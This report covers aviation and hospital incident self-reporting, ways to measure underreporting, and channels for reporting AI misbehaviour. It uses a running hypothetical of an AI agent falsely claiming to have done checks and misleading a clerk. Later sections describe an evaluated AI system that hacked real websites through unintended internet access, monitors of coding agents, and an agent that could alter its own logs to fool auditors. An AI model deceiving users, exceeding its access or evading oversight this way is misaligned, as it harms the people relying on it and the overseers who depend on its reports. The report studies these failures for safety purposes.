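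The FAA cannot trace a pilot through a report to NASA, but having filed one can protect the pilot if the FAA learns of the error another way. A pilot therefore loses little by reporting beyond the time it takes to fill in the form. The clerk has no such option, because a report to the firm goes to the people who can impose the penalty. Reynard considers the ban on using reports for enforcement essential, but thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver of penalties.

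The waiver doesn't apply to air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme. It also limits only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop an airline that discovers a pilot's mistake from disciplining the pilot.

### Does the waiver let careless people off?

In 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver while still keeping reporters' names secret. The waiver was broader then, and if anyone reported an incident in time, everyone involved in it escaped punishment. According to Eisenbraun, Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented another 116. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

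Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed how much harm the waiver had done. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't or couldn't check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Another 40% involved problems with the FAA's own equipment or procedures. If both percentages refer to the same 116 cases and don't overlap, that leaves about 37 cases over two years.

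One of the weaker arguments for keeping the waiver was that none of the known abuses had involved an accident, since accidents had never qualified for it. Neither side showed that the waiver had made pilots more or less careful. The figures covered violations that the FAA couldn't punish, not how often pilots committed violations overall.

The two sides compromised, and the FAA tightened the waiver in July 1979. It now protects only the person who reports, and the FAA can still record the violation. A pilot with a recorded violation can't get another waiver for five years.

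Reporting grew under the stricter terms, despite fears that people would stop reporting without nearly complete immunity. NASA had received about 16,000 reports in the three years before the dispute, or between 5,000 and 6,000 a year. Reynard gives a total of more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s, which works out at roughly 17,500 a year after the dispute. Air traffic also grew and more people got to know the system, so a broader waiver might have attracted even more reports.

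The exclusions address much of the objection about careless people. Deliberate violations don't qualify, so a pilot cannot plan to break a rule and then claim the waiver. The waiver also doesn't protect a pilot whose inattention causes an accident, or one who keeps making mistakes that the FAA discovers. Inadvertent violations can still be careless, so the waiver does spare some careless people a penalty, but in return NASA learns about errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

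An employer that copied the FAA's exclusions could leave out many of the people whom an AI system had persuaded to bypass a safeguard. A clerk who misread a digit would qualify, but one who knowingly skipped the phone call because the agent claimed to have checked probably would not. If the employer treated a lost payment like an accident, it would also exclude anyone whose mistake had cost money.

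### Denmark makes silence an offence

The best-documented increase in self-reports happened in Denmark. Naviair, which employs the country's air traffic controllers, describes it in a contribution to EUROCONTROL's guidance on just culture.

Before 2001, Danish controllers often kept quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. They were supposed to report these events, but the authorities had prosecuted controllers for them, and a controller could face a fine or a suspended licence. Danish media also covered airline safety lapses aggressively. Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic as Denmark but considerably more reports.

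In 2000, the chair of the Danish controllers' association said on prime-time television news that controllers weren't reporting losses of separation because they feared punishment and exposure. A parliamentary committee then invited the association to explain the problem, and in May 2001 Parliament unanimously passed a law.

Under the law, controllers, pilots and other licensed staff would not face prosecution or discipline over an incident if they reported it within 72 hours. This protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Reports were confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and revealing a reporter's identity was an offence. The aviation regulator would publish statistics without names twice a year to keep the public informed. The law also made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report.

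Controllers were sceptical at first. They asked whether they could trust the system, what Naviair would use the reports for, and why they should do more paperwork. Naviair's management wrote to every controller, and its incident investigators ran an extensive briefing campaign. The investigators had to stay qualified as working controllers, which Naviair thinks helped their credibility.

The system opened on 15 August 2001 and received 20 reports in its first 24 hours. Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. Naviair points out that these totals aren't comparable, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event they hadn't needed to report before.

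Losses of separation give a fairer comparison, because controllers had to report them under both systems. Reports rose from an average of about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years after the change. Controllers had also feared punishment most for these events, so the increase is good evidence that people will report more of their own errors when the rules change.

This is weaker evidence that immunity alone caused the increase, because the fine and the duty placed on pilots also made silence riskier. If a pilot reported a loss of separation and the controller did not, the controller had no immunity. Management's campaign may also have helped, as may having a single place to send reports, which had previously gone to different departments.

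Nobody knows how many losses of separation happened in those years, so part of the increase in reports could reflect an increase in incidents. Naviair was also judging its own reform. But many incidents had probably gone unreported before, since the number of reports was low compared with Sweden's and controllers had publicly admitted that they were hiding events.

Even after the reform, some controllers felt blamed when they read an investigation's conclusions, because most of the incidents Naviair investigated resulted from human mistakes. When the regulator published its first statistics, most of the press focused more on how unsafe Danish aviation appeared than on the new system. Naviair expected the system's hardest test to come after a fatal crash, when the public might want somebody punished.

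### Where European law withdraws protection

EU Regulation 376/2014 has applied similar principles since November 2015. It requires aviation staff to report certain kinds of safety event within 72 hours of learning of them, and requires organisations to accept voluntary reports of other events. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report reveals, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this.

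The regulation withdraws protection in two situations. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is when someone seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails to take the care the job plainly requires, causing foreseeable harm or seriously endangering aviation safety. Ordinary carelessness falls well short of this second exception.

Unlike the American waiver, the regulation directly limits what an employer can do. However, reports usually go to the employer first, so staff have to trust it to follow the rules. They also have to guess how managers will classify what they did. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, which used interviews and surveys at airlines in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, found that pilots and managers disagreed about who was culpable and where acceptable behaviour ended. A pilot could believe a shortcut was reasonable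 and learn only after reporting it that a manager considered it wilful.

### Pilots who trust the system and still stay silent

European pilots seem to trust their employers more than Australian pilots do. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and compared their answers with those from an earlier Australian study:

| Pilots based in | Trusted their airline's just culture | Had failed to report, or had under-reported, safety information |
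|---|---|---|
| Europe | 84% | 33% |
| Australia | 57% | 53% |

European law gives just culture a legal basis, which could explain the difference, but the law's effect is unknown, according to the study. The two groups also worked for different airlines and answered at different times, and the comparison did not measure European pilots' trust before and after the regulation. Pilots who volunteer for a survey about reporting may also differ from those who ignore it, because some may be unusually committed to safety and others may have a grievance.

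The Australian figures are uncertain too. *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, which appears to be the earlier study, surveyed 270 pilots and reports that 54% lacked confidence in their organisation's just culture. That doesn't fit with the other paper's finding that 57% trusted it, unless the two papers counted the answers differently. The earlier paper also reports that this lack of confidence led pilots to withhold some or all safety information, mainly because they feared reprisals from their employer.

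Even in Europe, trust was not always enough to get pilots to report. If 84% of the pilots surveyed trusted their airline and 33% had held something back, at least 17% must have done both. Some of these pilots may have been thinking of an incident from years earlier or at a different airline. Others may have had reasons to stay silent that a fair employer can't remove.

Shame may be one reason pilots don't report their errors. For *Why Commercial Pilots Voluntarily Report Self-Inflicted Incidents*, Sieberichs and Kluge held a discussion in German with seven safety experts from a single European airline. The experts thought pilots were less likely to report breaking a rule than making an unintentional error. They also thought pilots found it hardest to admit poor manual flying, the skill they most wanted to be good at, and that shame grew with seniority. Instructors, for example, might feel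 they should no longer make mistakes.

The experts described other obstacles that no waiver would fix. Some pilots never notice the incident. One believed an aircraft had banked no more than 25 degrees when the flight recorder showed 50. An event can also seem less serious after a couple of nights at home. Pilots who do report sometimes write only two lines, to protect themselves in case the airline finds the event in its flight data. Such a report might meet a deadline but explain little about what went wrong.

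These are impressions, not measured rates, from seven experts who knew the moderators personally. But the experts handled safety reports as part of their work, and their account resembles what people said after clicking on phishing emails. Their account also suggests that the clerk might find it easier to report an agent's false statement than to report skipping the phone call.

### The same waiver, but few reports from mechanics

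Aircraft mechanics qualify for the FAA's waiver on the same terms as pilots, yet they send NASA far fewer reports. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. Norman's *Whether Report?* estimates from 2022 figures that mechanics under-reported by about 96%, after adjusting for the size of each occupation. That estimate seems to use pilots as the standard, so its accuracy depends on whether a mechanic encounters as many reportable events as a pilot does.

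Norman's survey of American aviation staff, with about 400 responses and follow-up interviews, suggests why mechanics hold back from reporting errors. Nearly all the mechanics and air traffic controllers said their reporting programmes offered little help after a mistake, and that any response was often punitive or felt that way. Up to 30 mechanics can work on an aircraft during a major overhaul, but one person signs it off as safe to fly. That person is in a similar position to the clerk, whose name is on an approval that relied on work the agent claimed to have done.

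Hearing nothing after reporting also discouraged people in all four occupations that Norman studied. One controller didn't trust the review committee to share its findings, and so reviewed the recordings of an event before reporting it. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) quotes John Goglia, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, who thinks a good response matters more than confidentiality. He argues that people who know an operation can usually work out who sent a report anyway. One major airline requires managers to give staff an answer by the end of the shift, even if only that the safety committee now has the matter.

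This is opinion based on experience, not the result of a trial, and confidentiality may matter more to people who have their own mistake to admit. But it fits the clerk's case, because the firm can't hide who approved the payment. The clerk's decision to report will therefore depend more on how managers respond than on confidentiality.

### What the number of reports can show

NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. According to Reynard, people admitted human errors in more than 70% of the reports received by the mid-1990s. This is strong evidence that a reporting system can persuade large numbers of people to describe their mistakes. The reporting rate is unknown, however, because nobody knows how many errors people didn't report.

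Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The drop in 2020 probably happened because airlines flew far less during the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about pilots' willingness to report. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed the increase in 2023. More flying could explain much of it, and the total was still slightly below 2019's.

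Airlines can also run their own reporting programmes and send copies of the reports to NASA electronically, so some reports reach NASA without their writers separately deciding to send them. If more airlines do this, NASA's total will rise even if their staff report no more often. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that argues for confidential reporting, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, although people sometimes treat them as one.

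An organisation can also lose reports after people have made them. In 1981, the FAA fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, the agency then often cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never entered the agency's database.

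The FAA had left out pilots' reports of near collisions that its inspectors hadn't investigated or that had never reached headquarters. When it recounted, the total for 1983 rose from 286 to 475, and the total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near collisions had been increasing, contrary to the official figures.

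## How many errors still go unreported, and how can the gap be measured?

If American hospitals are any guide, most errors still go unreported. When government reviewers compared patients' records with hospitals' incident reports, staff had reported about one in seven of the events that harmed patients. Many hospitals have promised not to punish honest errors, but there is little sign that this promise alone gets people to report them. This evidence comes from medicine and laboratories, so it applies to AI only by analogy. However, firms could measure their own gap in a similar way, by comparing staff reports with the logs that AI agents leave.

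### What patients' records reveal

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had doctors search for harm in the records of a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported the harm the doctors found. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that the hospitals' systems had captured only 14% of these events.

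Staff reported 40 of the 293 events. They were no better at reporting the most serious harm, with only 2 reports for the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. They reported every fall, but only one of 17 events linked to catheters, such as infections. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, and a fall happens at a definite moment, while an infection develops over days. The clerk's missing $40,000 is more like a fall, while an agent that slightly distorts every summary it writes does harm gradually, more like an infection.

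HHS OIG also asked hospital administrators why staff hadn't reported events. The administrators thought staff hadn't seen 62% of all the events as reportable, often because there was no visible error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were the kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. These are the administrators' guesses, and a nurse who hid a mistake out of fear would probably look to them like one who hadn't recognised it as reportable. The figures therefore can't show how often staff stayed silent deliberately.

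Patients can come to harm without anyone making an error, so the 14% is also not the share of mistakes that people admitted. The figure may be slightly too low, because HHS OIG asked about the events two years later and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for legal reasons.

A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), covered patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%.

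The newer figure of 35% also counts harm that hospitals found by means other than staff reports, most commonly reviews of medical records (54% of captured events) and real-time monitoring of patients (40%). The rise from 14% therefore doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report.

Narrow definitions explain part of the remaining gap. Staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Several hospitals required a report only when an event led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Similarly, a firm that asked its clerks to report only AI errors that lost money would not learn of most near misses.

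### Hospitals that adopted just culture

*An assessment of the impact of just culture* (Edwards, 2018) combined a survey of 270 American hospitals with public quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. Of these hospitals, 211 (78%) had adopted just culture. Yet staff were no more likely than before to describe the response to errors as non-punitive, and hospitals with just culture had no better quality ratings than those without it.

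HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals* reports that more than half of the hospitals believed just culture had helped, but staff weren't reporting events more often. Edwards concluded that in such a hostile environment, "self-reporting would be career suicide". The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Some hospitals treated just culture as a full programme and others as a set of principles for nurses only, and the study didn't measure these differences. A flat national average could hide real improvement at the hospitals that took just culture seriously.

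Many hospital staff still doubt that they would be treated fairly after a mistake. In a 2024 survey of about 284,000 people at 445 American hospitals, only 64% gave favourable answers about how leaders treat staff who make mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Hospitals chose whether to submit their results, so the survey doesn't represent the whole country.

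A study in Cairo had more encouraging results. In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained 70 head nurses in just culture and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The staff nurses' later answers indicated much less silence and much more frequent and accurate error reporting. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers measured reporting with a questionnaire. Nurses who knew their managers had just taken the course may have felt they ought to give better answers.

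Better evidence is scarce. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021 on how organisations treat health workers after something goes wrong. Forty of the studies measured distress, which was generally lower among workers who were treated supportively. None followed staff over time to see whether supportive treatment affected how often they reported incidents.

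### Silence in the laboratory

For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 laboratory workers who worked with infectious agents and five aviation workers. Twelve of the laboratory workers said that their organisation had a reporting system but that people reported only serious incidents. Two worked where a manager encouraged reporting, and one had no reporting system.

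The twelve said they weighed up each incident before deciding whether to mention it. They feared blame, looking clumsy or losing their job, and some expected a report to bring only paperwork and more rules. One described a colleague who had skipped the required goggles while handling HIV samples. The vials burst and drops got into the colleague's eyes. Even with their own health at risk, the colleague was so afraid of a scolding that they took a lot of persuading to report it. Like the clerk, the colleague would have had to admit skipping a safeguard.

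One laboratory supervisor who encouraged reports said it took two or three years before the team stopped seeing them as negative. Even then, people kept most minor incidents to themselves.

An air traffic controller with over 30 years' experience remembered similar silence in aviation. In the early 1990s, the law required radar and voice recordings to be kept for 30 days. Controllers involved in a serious incident said nothing until the tapes were due for reuse, and called this being in the "30-day club". The cost model predicts this behaviour, because the chance of discovery drops sharply once the recordings are erased. A firm that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could create the same incentive.

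Vijayan recruited all 20 people through personal contacts and paraphrased their answers, so the interviews can't show how common such silence is. They are more useful for the reasons people gave.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to fetch a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was having a scan. Vaught couldn't find the drug in the computerised medicine cabinet, so she used an override and typed the first two letters of its brand name. Without noticing the warnings, she took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake to the hospital straight away.

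The hospital fired Vaught and didn't tell state regulators about the error. The authorities learned of it the next year from an anonymous complaint. Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide in 2019, and in March 2022 a jury found her guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught was prosecuted despite having reported her own error, though her report didn't set off the prosecution. The American Nurses Association warned that treating honest mistakes as crimes would discourage people from reporting them. This is plausible, but it is unclear whether reporting fell. Kyriakeli and colleagues, whose review covers the years around the trial, found no study that tracked this, though they weren't looking for effects of this case in particular.

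Researchers could test whether the verdict made nurses less likely to report errors by comparing reports with patients' records from before and after it, both in Tennessee and in states where nurses had less reason to fear prosecution. This would be a better test than counting reports alone, because a drop in reports might also mean that hospitals made fewer errors.

### Who decides that an error was reckless?

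Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher known for his work on just culture, argues that organisations worry too much about where to draw the line between honest error and recklessness, and not enough about who draws it. On this view, whoever calls an act "negligent" is making a judgement rather than an observation, usually after learning how badly the act ended, and may have interests of their own.

Vaught's case shows how far such judgements can differ. Tennessee's health department at first saw no reason to discipline her, but the state nursing board later revoked her licence. The prosecutors called her conduct reckless, but the jury found it negligent. Vaught said nurses at the hospital routinely used overrides at the time, which would make hers look more like a habit the hospital had allowed. A nurse deciding whether to admit an error can't know which of these people will judge it.

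The clerk faces the same problem if the manager who bought the AI agent also decides whether skipping the phone call was reckless, because that manager has a reason to blame the clerk. Dekker's argument is a good reason to decide beforehand who will judge, and to include someone who knows the work, though it doesn't show that a firm can do without a line between acceptable and reckless conduct.

Dekker also questions the belief that reporting leads to learning, and learning to safety. In *Safety Reporting and Honest Disclosure*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, he calls this belief "almost an article of faith" and says the safety literature offers only modest systematic evidence for these links.

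The hospital studies support his doubts. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed their policies after five. In the follow-up, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events on which HHS OIG had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. However, a report can be worthwhile even if the organisation learns nothing general from it, for example if it comes in time to recover a payment.

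### Why better-led teams recorded more errors

A low number of reports can mean that people make few errors or that they hide them. The best-known demonstration, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), compared eight units at two American teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit.

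Units that rated their nurse managers and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors. The correlation between errors and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A researcher who hadn't seen the error figures observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes one nurse who had made an error: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

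The correlations between errors and the manager's coaching also fit this explanation. The correlation was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody had volunteered them, but 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, for errors that also turned up in patients' charts. If the better-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. But eight units are too few to be confident that the two correlations really differ, and Edmondson acknowledged that the study couldn't separate errors made from errors detected.

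Other studies have found the opposite pattern. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Some relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, so, like any count of reports, they can miss errors that nurses don't disclose. Good leadership could also both increase reporting and prevent errors, so the recorded number could rise or fall.

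A rising count may therefore be good news, but an organisation can't tell from the count alone. Ten of the hospital administrators HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 study made the same point about their own systems. An organisation needs a second source that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report.

### Estimating the incidents nobody found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

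Suppose that over three months, clerks at a large firm report 40 incidents in which an AI agent falsely claimed to have checked a supplier's details. Auditors who haven't seen the reports search the agent's logs and find 50 such incidents. Ten incidents are on both lists.

Of the 50 incidents that the auditors found, clerks had reported 10, or 20%. If the audit is a fair sample, clerks reported about 20% of all incidents. Their 40 reports are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 200. The general formula is

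N = (A × B) / M

where A is the number of incidents reported, B is the number found by the audit, M is the number on both lists, and N is the estimated total. Here, 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so another 120 probably escaped both the clerks' reports and the auditors.

The same calculation can show what a rise in reports means. In the last two rows of this table, clerks report twice as many incidents as before, but for different reasons:

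| Period | Reported | Found by audit | On both lists | Estimated total | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 | 20% |
| Later, if clerks are more willing to report | 80 | 50 | 20 | 200 | 40% |
| Later, if the agent misleads more often | 80 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 20% |

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 10 matches among 50 audited incidents, the reporting rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%, which puts the total between roughly 120 and 360. Matching also has to be accurate. If the auditors missed three of the ten matches because a clerk had written "wrong account number" without naming the agent, the estimated total would rise from 200 to 286.

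A firm can measure the reporting rate without estimating the total number of incidents. It can take a random sample of the agent's work, look for incidents and count how many of them somebody had reported. HHS OIG did much the same with patients' records. But the sample has to be large. To measure a 20% reporting rate to within five percentage points, the firm would need about 250 incidents. If one approval in a hundred contains a false claim, auditors would have to check about 25,000 approvals to find that many.

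Besides planting errors, a firm could use an anonymous survey to ask people how many incidents they kept to themselves. This can help count incidents that don't appear in any log, but it will miss deceptions that people never noticed.

### When both sources miss the same things

Capture-recapture works only if an incident's appearance on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. In practice, some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Clerks and auditors both notice a payment to the wrong account, but both may miss a slightly misleading summary.

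Suppose there are really 400 incidents, of which 100 are obvious and 300 are subtle. Clerks report half of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, and auditors find the same proportions:

| Type of incident | Actual number | Reported | Found by audit | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Subtle | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 400 | 80 | 80 | 28 |

The formula gives 80 × 80 / 28, or about 229 incidents, when there are really 400. It also makes the reporting rate look like 35% instead of 20%. Estimating each type separately would give the right answer in this example, but only if the firm could tell the types apart.

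The auditors can also create the problem. In the earlier example with 200 incidents, suppose they did their own search but also opened the log for every incident a clerk had reported. All 40 reported incidents would then be on both lists, and the auditors' list would also include the 40 unreported ones they found on their own. The formula would give a total of 80 and a reporting rate of 50%. If the auditors instead skipped cases that somebody had already reported, the overlap would shrink and the estimated total would be too high. They should do their search before they see any reports.

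A third source, such as complaints from suppliers, can help reveal these links, and statistical models can allow for some of them. But adding more lists can't reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them. Suppose the agent also misled clerks 300 times in ways that neither the clerks nor anyone checking the logs could detect, for example by leaving out a fact that nobody knew to look for. The counts would still be 40, 50 and 10 and the estimate 200, but the real total would be 500 and the real reporting rate 8%.

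This limit matters more for AI manipulation than for most hospital errors, because the manipulation may be designed to go unnoticed. If the agent writes part of the log itself, it could mislead the clerk and the auditors in the same way. Records that the agent can't alter, such as the phone system's list of calls, make a better second source.

### When managers set a target

Counts of reports become less informative once someone's pay or reputation depends on them. If a manager must halve the number of incidents, the easiest way is to discourage reports. In the example with 200 incidents, reports could fall from 40 to 20 without the agent misleading anyone less often. Some laboratory workers Vijayan interviewed said an official goal of zero incidents was one reason people kept quiet. If a hospital had rewarded Edmondson's units for low error counts, it would probably have rewarded some of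 the units where nurses were most afraid to speak.

A target for more reports can raise the count without revealing more incidents. If 100 clerks each had to file two reports in three months, the firm would receive 200, the same as the estimated number of incidents. Most of those reports could be trivial or mistaken, and the clerks might still be hiding 160 real incidents.

Managers can also raise a reporting rate without getting any more reports, by changing what counts as an incident. In the 2012 hospital study, staff had reported 14% of all harm events. If HHS OIG had left out every event that administrators thought staff wouldn't have considered reportable, the rate would have been about 36%.

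## Where can suspicious AI behaviour be reported today, and is the reporter protected?

Developers, regulators and independent groups all accept reports of suspicious AI behaviour, and several of their channels would accept one from someone whose own mistake was involved. They promise that person very little, because most of the protection covers the act of reporting and an employer can still punish the mistake that the report reveals. This evidence is directly about AI, but it consists mainly of policies and laws. These show what organisations have promised, not how many people use the channels or what happens to them afterwards.

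### OpenAI protects the report but not the mistake

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI asks a coding agent to change a shared system. The agent falsely claims that a colleague has approved the change, and the engineer lets it go ahead without checking. The engineer is in much the same position as the clerk, but works for a company that has published its rules on raising concerns.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It invites them to report "AI Safety Concerns", meaning good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. One of the policy's examples is a model whose misleading outputs could cause harm, so the engineer's report would qualify. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention, and would still be protected under the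 policy if the report turned out to be false.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines as adverse action taken against someone for using the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns. Staff who retaliate can lose their jobs. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could give a poor review to an engineer who skipped a check and say that it had nothing to do with the engineer's report. OpenAI hasn't promised leniency to people who reveal their own mistakes when they report, though it may well treat them kindly.

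The engineer also can't be sure how OpenAI would classify the mistake. Breaking the company's own AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional, but the policy's examples of security misconduct, such as bypassing access controls, don't include that condition. An honest mistake with an agent could be classed as either a safety policy violation or a security violation.

OpenAI staff can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team can use the line to ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. This would suit someone who had spotted a general weakness in a model, but it would give less protection to an engineer reporting a change they had let through, because the change log probably names them.

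OpenAI aims to reply to reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns, and promises only that people who report them anonymously will be told when the review is over. It also prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary work discussions first, which would mean the engineer telling the colleagues whose opinion probably matters most.

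AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed an earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly addresses eight of them, and calls it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI company has published. But AIWI doubts that staff could enforce the policy's promises in court, because American employment contracts usually let managers dismiss people freely. It also found no way to appeal against an outcome and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works.

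### Anthropic hears about most oddities informally

Anthropic lists three channels for staff with safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI, the policy behind the anonymous channel is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. The policy covers employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators.

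If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, misled an employee in routine work, the employee might have no violation of that policy to report. They would be more likely to report the behaviour informally. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes employees routinely reporting surprising or worrying behaviour with a thumbs-down button or in internal chat channels. They do so most readily in the first few days of using a new model.

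Pressing a button takes an employee almost no effort, and they don't have to explain what they did after believing the model. A chat message can give more detail, but colleagues may read it. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of these reports it receives, or how many concern behaviour that fooled someone rather than behaviour that someone caught in time.

An employee who carelessly approved an agent's harmful command would have to report their own inattention along with the agent's conduct. Such lapses could easily happen. Most users of Anthropic's coding tool let it change code and run simple commands without asking. The tool usually asks a person before running other commands, but Anthropic thinks this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant. Reviewers almost never find anything malicious, so they stop being careful.

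Anthropic also looks for misbehaviour without relying on staff to report it. For more than 90% of employees, a second AI model checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that the coding tool produces. It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filter and summarise the alerts, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a test on 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, the checking model caught 91%. This monitoring is aimed at misaligned actions and might miss an agent that falsely claims to have run a check.

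People outside Anthropic can press the same thumbs-down button or email a safety address. The company also learns of strange behaviour from social media. Even where it doesn't monitor its models directly, it expects to hear about a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents from the users affected. That may be optimistic, since American hospital staff left most of the worst harm unreported even though they had a reporting system at work.

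A report that reaches Anthropic may not lead to much. The company assigns more people to major problems and is less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. It hadn't evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned models. A single complaint about a supplier's bank details would probably get low priority unless someone connected it to other complaints.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Some of these had initially gone unnoticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that an AI system under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three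 incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review of old records, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

Anthropic has since extended its automated checks to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### European duties that start in 2027

Under the EU's AI Act, the clerk's firm is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk, it must tell the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the authorities, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

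Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the Act lets companies send an incomplete report first and add the details later. This helps when the cause is still unclear, as it often will be if an AI system has misled somebody.

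These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The clerk's case would probably fall outside the rules even then, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A serious incident also has to involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a loss of $40,000 may not be serious enough. The duties would be more likely to apply if the firm used a similar agent to screen job applicants.

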